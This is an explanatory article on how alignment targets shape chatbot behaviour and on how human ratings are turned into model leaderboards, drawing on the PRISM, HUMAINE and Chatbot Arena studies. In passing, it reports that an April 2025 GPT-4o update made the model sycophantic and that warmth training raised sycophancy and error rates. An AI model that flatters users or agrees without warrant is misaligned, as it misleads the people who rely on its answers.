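# Do people prefer differently aligned language models?

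## What it means to compare differently aligned models

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a user's message. The companies that develop these models have considerable control over how warm their tone is, which requests they refuse, and whether they offer opinions on contested questions. This work is part of alignment, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) define in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* as steering the behaviour of AI towards a set of preferences or values. One model usually serves many people, who may not share those preferences. In April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference". To measure whether users disagree about which model is best, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people rate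 answers from 21 models.

Differently aligned models can have the same knowledge and still answer differently, because they have different alignment targets. An alignment target is the behaviour a developer trains a model toward, using feedback data, written principles or both. For example, a user might write that she is sick of her job and ask three models from different developers whether she should quit. The blunt model advises her to stay until she has another offer, and adds that a bad month is a poor reason to give up a salary. The warm model says she must be worn out, assures her that wanting to leave is understandable, and asks what has been hardest. The non-committal model lists reasons to leave and reasons to stay, mentions savings and notice periods, and leaves the decision to her.

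Users might disagree about which of these answers is best. Someone who half suspects that she is being rash may want the blunt reply. Someone whose family has already given her that lecture may find it useless and prefer the warm reply, and someone who dislikes getting any life advice from software would probably prefer the list of considerations. But nearly everyone might just as easily like the warm answer best. Then users would hardly disagree, and the worry would instead be whether the answer they like is good for them.

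### How a target enters a model

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, which gives it language and knowledge but no settled way of answering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

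OpenAI uses "base model" for the model before any of these later steps. Experimenters use the term more loosely for the shared model from which they make differently tuned versions, and this looser sense is the useful one for comparisons. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 530 of the original participants, started from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta had already tuned this open model for general chat, so the study's base model already had its own target.

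Human ratings enter through preference fine-tuning. People see several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In *PRISM-X* the method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works straight from pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_1$ and rejected answer $y_2$, DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

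$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base model gives to it, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from its base. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose raters preferred the warm answer to the question about quitting over the blunt one. If training doubles the probability of the warm answer and halves the probability of the blunt one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63, and training continues in that direction.

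The formula contains no term for warmth. The target is implicit in the pairs, so if the warm answers that raters picked were also longer, the model will learn to write at length as well. If half of the raters prefer the warm answer and half the blunt one, the loss on that pair is lowest when the model moves toward neither. If 60 per cent prefer the warm answer, the model moves toward warmth for everyone, including the other 40 per cent. Pooled training of this kind cannot separate the two groups' preferences unless the groups also write different prompts.

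Ratings can also pull a model away from the behavior its developer intended. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned praise). The model became noticeably more sycophantic, which OpenAI's written principles discourage, and the company withdrew the update within days.

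Written principles are another way to give a model a target. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target for training and evaluation. The guidance can be specific. For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should give a structured plan that notes the heavy regulation, and opening with the ethics of selling tobacco counts as a violation. Another developer could reasonably want the opposite. Much of the guidance on tone consists of defaults that users and developers can override, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that these defaults will not work for everybody.

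Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has explained that it turns such a text into training material by having Claude use the company's constitution to generate example conversations, responses in line with the stated values, and rankings of possible responses. Those rankings have the same form as human preference data, but they are based on the document instead of a human rater's judgment. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* is a proposed text that would apply to the user who wants to quit her job. It suggests that a model point out when a decision is unusually consequential and ask whether someone should make it quickly or alone, while keeping to the question the user brought. A model with that target would give her a fourth answer, somewhere between the blunt one and the list.

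The quickest way to change a model's behaviour is to change its system prompt, which requires no training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, and OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* explains that it guides tone, level of detail and style. In April 2025 OpenAI used a new system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy; restoring the earlier model took about another 24 hours. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the Claude apps use a system prompt in every conversation, but that updates to it do not reach the interface other companies' software uses to call the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the app's system prompt than it did through that interface with no system prompt. People comparing models can therefore see different behaviour from Claude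 Opus 5 depending on the system prompt.

### Stated, contextual and revealed preferences

There are several kinds of evidence about what people want from a model, and writers often fail to distinguish them. People express a stated preference when they describe, in a survey or in free text, what a model should be like. They express a contextual preference when they rate or choose between actual answers in a conversation. The user with the unhappy job may well say that she values honesty above all and then choose the warm answer from the three in front of her.

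In PRISM, the two kinds of preference differed. Kirk and colleagues asked participants beforehand how important various qualities were to them, such as factual accuracy or creativity. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had performed on these qualities and how much each had mattered to their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier ones. People may still be right about what they value, because if all the answers on the screen are about equally accurate, accuracy cannot decide between them, however much the rater cares about it. Kirk and colleagues mention the conversation, the models and the design of the task as possible explanations for the weak correlation.

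Kirk and colleagues deliberately avoid calling the ratings "revealed" preferences, even though they come from behaviour and not from a questionnaire. Economists use "revealed preference" to refer to a set of assumptions under which one can infer what people prefer from what they choose, roughly that people choose consistently and take the option they value most among those available. That inference is much less reliable for a rating than for a purchase, because a person who moves a slider from "Terrible" towards "Perfect" gives up nothing and does not have to live with the model afterwards.

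*PRISM-X* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to four models side by side, rate them, and name the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each. The model people rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72.3 per cent of cases. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched these explicit judgements only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random picks. These behavioural signals may be poor measures of preference, since people also write more to a model that has misunderstood them. Either way, a finding about which model people use most is weak evidence about which model they would rate highest.

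### Topic, skill and wanted behaviour

Suppose now that two people have given honest ratings and favour different models. It does not yet follow that they disagree about alignment.

Two people may prefer different models because they asked about different things. One might want a recipe while the other wants to argue about abortion, and a model that is pleasant to talk to about cooking may refuse to argue about abortion. If they had swapped questions, each might have preferred the other model.

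The models may also differ in skill. If a user in Leeds and a user in Nairobi both ask whether they can leave a job without notice, and one of the models answers accurately about British employment law but vaguely about Kenyan law, the users will prefer different models even though both want a correct answer. Differences in topic and skill often combine. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, men will seem to dislike GPT-4.

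Two people disagree about alignment only when they read the same competent answers to the same question and want different behaviour from the model. For example, one wants to be told that she is making a mistake and the other does not. Only this kind of disagreement gives a developer reason to doubt that one alignment target can suit both. If the problem is that the model lacks skill, both will welcome a more capable one.

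PRISM shows some sign of such disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of practically identical opening prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and ratings still differed when the question was the same. Topic therefore can't explain these differences, but inconsistency in how individuals score could, and fourteen people is a very small sample.

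Differences in skill are harder to set aside, because changing a model's alignment target can also change its skill. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Oxford researchers trained five major models to be warmer and more empathetic. That change alone made the models answer incorrectly more often, including on medical questions and conspiracy theories. A user who votes against a warm model may therefore dislike the warmth or may have noticed the mistakes, and we can't tell which from her vote.

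### Comparing products and comparing versions

Most comparisons that reach the public are between finished products. A team writing in INSEAD Knowledge gave eight leading models the same workplace dilemma, about a colleague who may be impaired while doing a job that others depend on, and found four distinct advisory personalities. This can help someone choose a product. But products from different companies differ in size, training text, feedback data and system prompt, and the applications around the models add further differences, such as memory. If users preferred one of the eight, we could not tell which of these differences they were responding to.

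Two models from one company can also differ in more than their alignment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users protested, and Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* attributes the protests to a less conversational and friendly tone. This may well be right, but the two models also differed in other ways, so the episode shows that some people missed GPT-4o without establishing why.

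Comparing versions of one base model removes most of this uncertainty. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues left one copy of Llama as it was, tuned another on the pooled ratings from PRISM, and tuned a further one to adapt to each individual's ratings as well. Participants talked to the models without knowing which was which, and in the opening turn every model answered the same prompt. The copies had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text. If people choose a tuned copy more often than the untouched one, the tuning caused it, because nothing else differed systematically between them.

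However, the causal claim is about the tuning as a whole, and tuning rarely changes only one trait. In *PRISM-X*, the untouched model's first answers averaged 306 characters and those of the two tuned copies averaged 355, and participants tended to favour longer answers. Part of what looks like better alignment is therefore probably length. The experiment also had a fourth model, which received a description of the user in its system prompt and no extra training. For some participants, this model was a Llama with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, so the four models did not always share the same base.

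A controlled comparison can show that changing a model's alignment target wins it more votes on average, but not that people disagree about the change. To show disagreement, a study must find that the same change wins votes from some people and loses them from others, and that these differences are larger than each person's own inconsistency would produce. This requires many ratings from each person, which few experiments collect.

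Much of the richest evidence on individual raters comes from PRISM, whose participants rated models in November and December 2023. These data are too old to show which model a given group would now prefer. They cover 21 models of that time, which were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in its first year. The users have changed too, and among those who returned for *PRISM-X* in September 2025, daily use of language models had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent.

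What people said they wanted changed much less. When Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants their own descriptions of good AI behaviour from 2023, 92 per cent agreed that these still held, though nearly half made edits, mostly small ones. The method also still works, because participants judge whatever answers are on the screen, regardless of which models produced them. The late-2023 ranking of models is out of date, but the ratings can still show how people use a rating scale and how the choice of raters affects which model wins.

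## How individual ratings become a ranking of models

A ranking of models starts with individual judgements, each from one person who has read a few answers. Whoever builds the ranking has to decide which models each person sees, what to ask, how to treat ties and which formula to use. Some of these decisions hide disagreement between people, and others can make people seem to disagree when they don't.

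### From conversation to vote

The best-known public ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 of these votes and notes that the data do not identify the voters, so one person may have cast many of them.

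In PRISM, paid volunteers wrote an opening prompt and used a slider to rate up to four answers from randomly chosen models. Four answers make six pairs, so one opening turn can produce six comparisons, while an Arena vote produces one. But because all six come from the same person and the same prompt, they provide less information than votes from six different people would.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a third design, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the UK and the US compared 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or a tie on five questions, including one about the overall winner. An algorithm favoured pairs of models whose outcome was hard to predict, because another vote on a predictable pair adds little information.

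The average PRISM participant rated only 14 of the 21 models. Kirk and colleagues treat the missing ratings as random, which is reasonable because the models were shown at random. Missing ratings also matter less than one might expect, because all the common methods can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them.

### Scales and choices

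Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it records how strongly someone prefers an answer, and partly because researchers can always turn ratings into choices but not the reverse. However, the same number may mean different things to different people.

Suppose three raters score the blunt and warm answers to the user who wants to quit her job. Two of them each give the blunt answer 75 and the warm one 70. The third gives the blunt answer 40 and the warm one 80. The warm answer has the higher average, 73 against 63, although two of the three raters prefer the blunt one. The average is useful if the third rater really cares that much more, but not if she just moves sliders further than other people do.

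Low scores are similarly hard to interpret. A participant who never gives a score above 20 may rate strictly, or may come from a community that all the models serve badly. Rescaling each person's scores to a common average removes the effect of strictness, along with any evidence of bad service. Kirk and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations. Rescaling did not change the order of the 21 models.

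Slider scores are also imprecise. In 44 cases, two or more models gave a PRISM participant identical answers, and the participant's scores for those answers differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend treating gaps smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties.

Asking people to choose between two answers avoids most of the problems that arise when they use a rating scale differently. If someone picks the blunt answer, her choice counts the same whatever a score of 75 means to her. But a slight preference also counts as much as a strong one, so a leaderboard built on choices cannot distinguish a model that many people slightly prefer from one that they greatly prefer.

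### Bradley-Terry scores and the Elo scale

Most leaderboards turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Each language model gets one number, $\theta$, and the chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

A program then searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This works better than counting wins because a model gets less credit for beating weak opponents. Arena shows some pairs much more often than others, so the calculation also gives less weight to each vote on a common pair.

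Leaderboards usually print the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. With $R$ for the rescaled score,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher-placed model. For a gap of 50 points the odds are $10^{50/400}$, or about 1.33 to 1, so the higher-placed model wins 57 per cent of votes and the lower-placed model wins 43 per cent. Moondra and colleagues give 53 per cent for the higher-placed model at the same gap, but that comes from using $e$ in place of 10, and their own formula yields 57.

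Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the platform's first leaderboard with Elo ratings. In the original Elo procedure, a model gains or loses points after every contest, with larger changes after an upset, so the same votes in a different order produce different scores. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that scores updated this way never converge to the true values, while scores fitted to all the votes at once do, provided that true values exist. Arena now fits all the votes at once, though the scale is still called "Elo".

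Giving each model a single score in effect assumes that all voters are noisy judges of the same underlying quality. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ in 57 per cent of votes. Every voter might find the two nearly equal and pick $A$ slightly more often, or 57 per cent of voters might always want $A$ and 43 per cent always want $B$. The gap in scores is 50 points in both cases, but in the second case voters disagree deeply. A narrow gap at the top of a leaderboard is therefore not evidence that users are indifferent.

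### Ties

The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side, as Moondra and colleagues do with the Arena votes, leaving out "both bad" votes. But very different votes can then produce the same score. If 25 of 100 people prefer $A$, 5 prefer $B$ and 70 can't choose, $A$ gets 60 points out of 100. $A$ also gets 60 if 60 people prefer it and 40 prefer $B$. Only 5 people would mind being given $A$ in the first case, compared with 40 in the second.

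Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives ties a probability of their own. Petrova and colleagues use it in this form:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

Here $\eta$ is the advantage of $A$ over $B$, and $\nu$ measures how readily people declare a tie. Among voters who do choose, the odds in favour of $A$ are $e^{2\eta}$. These odds are 5 to 1 in the example with 70 ties, where $\nu$ is about 6.3, and 1.5 to 1 in the example without ties, where $\nu$ is zero. The formula therefore distinguishes two cases that get the same score when ties count as half-wins.

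The value of $\nu$ depends heavily on the question. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 10 per cent of the time when asked for an overall winner and 65 per cent of the time on trust, ethics and safety.

### A random walk among models

Kirk and colleagues wanted scores that do not depend on the order of the votes or on how often each model appeared, and that they could compare between samples of participants. They used Pairwise Rank Centrality, which is related to the method Google first used to rank web pages. It can be pictured as a community that uses one model at a time. A challenger is picked at random, and the community switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate against the current model. This step is repeated many times. Each model's score is the long-run share of time the community spends using it, so models that tend to beat the others score higher.

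Suppose there are three models, where $A$ beats $B$ in 70 per cent of votes, $A$ beats $C$ in 60 per cent, and $B$ beats $C$ in 80 per cent. A community at $A$ compares it with $B$ half the time, and $A$ loses 30 per cent of those votes, so the community moves to $B$ with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15. The probability of each other move is also the current model's loss rate divided by two, and the remaining probability is the chance of staying.

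| Now at | Next at A | Next at B | Next at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In the long run, the share of time spent at each model stops changing. For $A$, this means $a = 0.65a + 0.35b + 0.30c$, and similar equations hold for $B$ and $C$. Since the three shares add up to 1, the solution is about 0.487 for $A$, 0.327 for $B$ and 0.186 for $C$.

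The first number does not mean that 49 per cent of people prefer $A$. The walk uses only pooled win rates, so, like the Bradley-Terry model, it cannot distinguish a divided population from an undecided one.

A single scale also cannot fully describe the results for these three models. If $A$ is stronger than $B$, it should beat $C$ more often than $B$ does, but it beats $C$ less often. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts $A$ 49 points above $B$ and $B$ 123 points above $C$. It predicts that $A$ beats $B$ 57 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 70. For $A$ against $C$ it predicts 73 per cent, compared with 60 in the votes, and for $B$ against $C$ it predicts 67, compared with 80. Chance can produce such a misfit when there are few votes. With many votes, the misfit suggests that people judge different pairs by different qualities, or that different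 people judged different pairs.

PRISM's version differs from the textbook walk in two ways, both of which pull the models closer together. First, PRISM treats any two scores within 5 points of each other as a tie, and counts each tie as one win and one loss for each model. A tie therefore weighs as much as two decisive votes. A model with six wins, two losses and two ties has a win rate of 67 per cent by this count, against 70 per cent if ties are half-wins.

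The second departure is a regularisation parameter of 1, which credits each model with a win before any votes are counted. If that means one extra win for each side of every pair, a win rate of 70 per cent becomes 69.8 in the full analysis, where an average pair had 168 comparisons. In a sample of 100 participants, an average pair had only 14 comparisons, and 70 per cent becomes 67.5. Kirk and colleagues varied both settings and also tried other formulas, including average scores and Elo. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed fairly stable, but models in the middle changed rank.

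### Scores for groups

Computing a separate ranking for each demographic group is an unreliable way to find out whether groups differ, because it produces so many scores that some will look different by chance. HUMAINE recruited 22 demographic groups to judge 28 models, which would make 616 group scores. Even if the groups had identical preferences, about 31 of those scores would fall outside their 95 per cent intervals and could be mistaken for real differences.

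Petrova and colleagues instead fit a single hierarchical model to all the votes. Each language model has a shared score, and a rater's age, ethnicity and politics each add an adjustment to it:

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_A - u_B)$$

Here $u_A$ is the sum of the three adjustments to model $A$ for that rater, and the factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. If older people like a model less than other people do, its adjustment for their age group is negative. The same calculation estimates all three kinds of adjustment, which makes it possible to tell whether a preference among, say, young Democrats is associated with their age or their politics.

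The calculation shrinks each adjustment toward zero, most strongly where votes are few. In a simplified example, a model wins 55 per cent of its votes overall but 70 per cent (14 out of 20) in one small group. With 20 votes, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 11 percentage points. If real differences between groups are usually around 5 points, most of the apparent difference is probably luck, and the best estimate for this group is between 57 and 58 per cent. With 2,000 votes and the same 70 per cent win rate, the estimate would be 69 per cent.

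The amount of shrinkage depends on how much groups really differ, which the model estimates from the votes and a starting assumption. Petrova and colleagues assumed that differences were small, with a typical adjustment for one age group turning an even contest into about 52 to 48, ignoring ties. A large difference could appear in their results only if the votes outweighed this assumption.

The drawback of shrinkage is that it also pulls real differences toward zero when a group is small. If a small group's ranking looks like everyone else's, the group may agree with everyone else, or it may have cast too few votes to show a difference. The analysis also adds the adjustments together, so it can't capture a taste peculiar to young Democrats and not shared by young people or Democrats in general. It has no adjustment for individuals, so if two Democrats of the same age and ethnicity want opposite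 things from a model, their disagreement is treated as noise.

### Length, formatting and who votes

Once the model has estimated the adjustments, Petrova and colleagues weight the groups by their census shares, so that the overall ranking reflects the population rather than the people who signed up. Arena's operators can't do this with votes that carry no information about the voter. People who compare chatbots in their free time probably differ from other users in what they ask and what they like, and more votes from them narrow the error margins without correcting the bias. Census weights don't fully remove bias either, because paid participants may differ from their neighbours in ways that no census measures.

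Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind Arena added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the difference between the two answers in length, and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The chance that $A$ wins becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

where $z$ holds the four differences, $\gamma$ holds their effects on votes, and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in DPO. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 words against 40 counts as a big difference and 500 against 520 as a tiny one. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If the features are in standard deviations, as is usual, one standard deviation of extra length is worth about 43 Elo points,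 enough to turn an even contest into 56 to 44.

With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the 2024 ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena still publishes the method on its current site, where Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang caution in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may be better because it contains more reasoning, and the correction then takes away credit the model had earned. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the approach to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. PRISM's 50-word limit kept differences in length small.

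Whether to correct for style depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. If the aim is to find which model reasons best, it makes sense to remove the effect of length. But a developer can train a model to be brief or effusive, and for people who care about that, style is part of the alignment target they are voting on. Style control also estimates a single effect of length for all voters. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, the estimate is near zero and the result doesn't show that they disagree.

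### Testing before release

The last distortion comes from developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

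The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary width and was unrelated to real Arena data. An unsigned critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated identical submissions and found an effect about a tenth the size Singh and colleagues claimed.

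In a more informative real test, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the model developer Cohere, secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual, but it shows that even identical models can have several others ranked between them. By a rough calculation, a score has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average. That gain is much smaller than the paper's simulation suggests, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

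Real versions differ, however. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Those margins of error overlap too, but part of such a gap may be real, in which case a developer who picks the winner has found the version that Arena's voters like better. Developers can also train for those voters directly. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena's rankings rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks.

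In the best-known case, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one the public could download. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version and tightened its rules.

Under Arena's policy of April 2026, every developer may still test several versions before release, and a model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive after it comes out. If the final score is based on those new votes, luck in the pre-release testing no longer inflates it. But a developer who released the favourite of 27 versions has still chosen an alignment target based on the preferences of Arena's voters, and everyone else who uses the model gets that target too.

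## Differences by age, politics, ethnicity and language

Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to find out whether different kinds of people rank chat models differently. They recruited 22 groups from the US and the UK: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political allegiances in the US and five in the UK. A Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three groups, so one comparison usually counts toward more than one group. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Half of the conversations ran to six turns or more. Participants made about 24,000 comparisons in total, but roughly one each, which is too few to rank models for any single user.

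All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and supplied those in this study. Prolific would benefit if developers concluded that they need a carefully recruited sample of each age group. The data are public, so others can check the analysis, but the size of the differences deserves more attention than the company's description of them.

### Age, politics and ethnicity

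Rankings differed most by age. Petrova and colleagues compared each of 28 models' rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older users, who ranked it first in both countries.

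Model ranks would differ somewhat between groups even if every group had the same preferences. With about 2,000 comparisons in a group, each model appears in about 140, so chance alone typically moves its win rate by 4 percentage points. The hierarchical calculation reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, and Petrova and colleagues don't report how much ranks differ between randomly formed groups.

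The ethnicity result is a rough substitute for that missing test. Ethnic groups and age groups are similar in size, so chance should shift ranks by similar amounts in both, probably by no more than the 1.3 places found for ethnicity. The shift for age is about twice that. The check is imperfect because the calculation shrinks each kind of difference by a different amount, but it suggests that the age difference is real and that much of the movement by ethnicity and politics could be noise. Which of those two differences is larger also varies between reports. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the company's summary of an earlier round with 27 models, describes disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, but in the later paper the shift is slightly larger for politics than for ethnicity.

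Models can shift by several places while the leader barely moves, because ranks don't measure the distance between models. Suppose the best model has an Elo score of 1,100, the next has 1,050, and the others follow at intervals of 5 points. If an age group rates one model in the middle of the ranking 16 points higher than other people do, that model climbs three places. But a 16-point lead means winning only about 52% of comparisons. If the same group also rates the leader 16 points lower, the leader is still 34 points ahead.

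Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead on the leaderboard and DeepSeek V3 was second. The next few models, including Magistral Medium, had overlapping margins of error, and many models further down were statistically indistinguishable. An average shift of 2.8 places can therefore come from small changes in how often people choose each model.

Petrova and colleagues estimate a 95.6 per cent probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best model overall, meaning that it has the highest average score when groups are weighted to match the census. This is not the share of people who prefer Gemini, and with enough votes even a narrow lead would produce such a high probability. The result is also compatible with Magistral ranking first among young Americans, who are a minority of the population.

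Prolific concluded in its 2025 summary that the differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. The later paper argues that a single leaderboard is insufficient. Both conclusions fit the numbers, and which one matters depends on who will use the model. A company choosing one model for all British and American adults would pick Gemini, while one building an app for students would have reason to test Magistral as well.

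In TechRadar's *AI's biggest blind spot isn't politics, it's your health*, a Prolific researcher reports the unexpected result that people across the political spectrum largely agree on which AI tools they prefer. But HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, and most did not choose politics. According to GPT-4.1's classification of the conversations, 71.5 per cent were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. A Democrat and a Republican who both ask about knee pain have little reason to want different answers, but they might still prefer different models after asking about gun control.

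Participants chose their own topics, and this complicates the result for age too. Younger participants may simply have asked about things that Magistral answers well. In 2025, Prolific said it still had to study how topic and demographics interact.

Petrova and colleagues also tested their assumption that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. They checked whether people in particular combinations of groups declared more or fewer ties than the separate effects would predict. In the US, the effects of age and politics were almost additive, and explained all but 7 per cent of the variation when added together. In the UK, adding the effects of politics and ethnicity left 50 per cent unexplained, and the largest deviation from the predicted tie rate was 8.5 percentage points. But some of these groups are very small, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, who supplied 26 observations.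 With a tie rate of about 11 per cent, chance typically moves the rate in a group of that size by 6 points. Tie rates also measure how readily people choose, so we can't tell from this test whether a combination of groups favours a particular model.

### Ties on trust and safety

HUMAINE's questions, apart from the one about the overall winner, came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings were closely correlated, so the researchers reduced the 30 qualities to four: task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity of interaction; and trust, ethics and safety.

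Participants rated the two models equal on trustworthiness in 65 per cent of comparisons, but equal overall in only 10 per cent. In at least 55 per cent of comparisons, therefore, they preferred one model overall while seeing no difference in trustworthiness, so perceived safety did not decide those preferences.

In at least 22 per cent of their comparisons, HUMAINE participants aged 18 to 34 preferred one model overall while judging both equally good at the task. They declared a tie on task performance 32 per cent of the time and a tie overall 9.7 per cent of the time. Among people aged 55 and over, the two rates were 39 and 12.5 per cent, so the share was at least 26 per cent. These comparisons are the closest HUMAINE comes to measuring preferences about behaviour between equally skilled models, although a participant may think two answers equally good when one of them is wrong. Communication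 style probably decided many of these comparisons, since ties on style were much rarer, at 17 to 20 per cent in every age group.

Prolific suggests that the ties on trust may have arisen because the leading models have reached a similar standard of safety, or because the question didn't apply to many conversations. The second explanation is more convincing, because people talked about subjects such as football and pasta. Two models can give equally harmless advice on these subjects even if one would help someone stalk an ex-partner and the other would refuse.

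A third possibility is that the models differed in ways participants couldn't see. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, and gets one correct answer and one confident mistake, needs to know some pharmacology to tell which is right. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, so this may well have happened. The high tie rate is therefore poor evidence that the models are equally safe. People can judge tone and helpfulness from a short conversation, but rarely whether a model is reliable or how it would respond to a dangerous request. Petrova and colleagues recommend building specific scenarios to test these qualities.

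The ranking on trust is also fragile because few votes were decisive. In the 2025 summary, xAI's Grok-3 had a small edge on this question, while in the later paper Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on all five questions. The paper contradicts itself on communication style, where its discussion names DeepSeek V3 as the leader. Still, the participants who did see a difference in trust were not just repeating their overall choice, since Magistral Medium came second for fluidity of interaction but twelfth for trust.

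### Rankings by language

HUMAINE covers two English-speaking countries. Moondra and colleagues used the language of each prompt to look for differences among Arena's anonymous voters worldwide. They fitted a pooled Bradley-Terry ranking of 52 models to 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 116 languages. They then grouped the same data by language, language family, type of task, and combinations such as Portuguese creative writing, and fitted 388 separate rankings, each from at least 50 votes.

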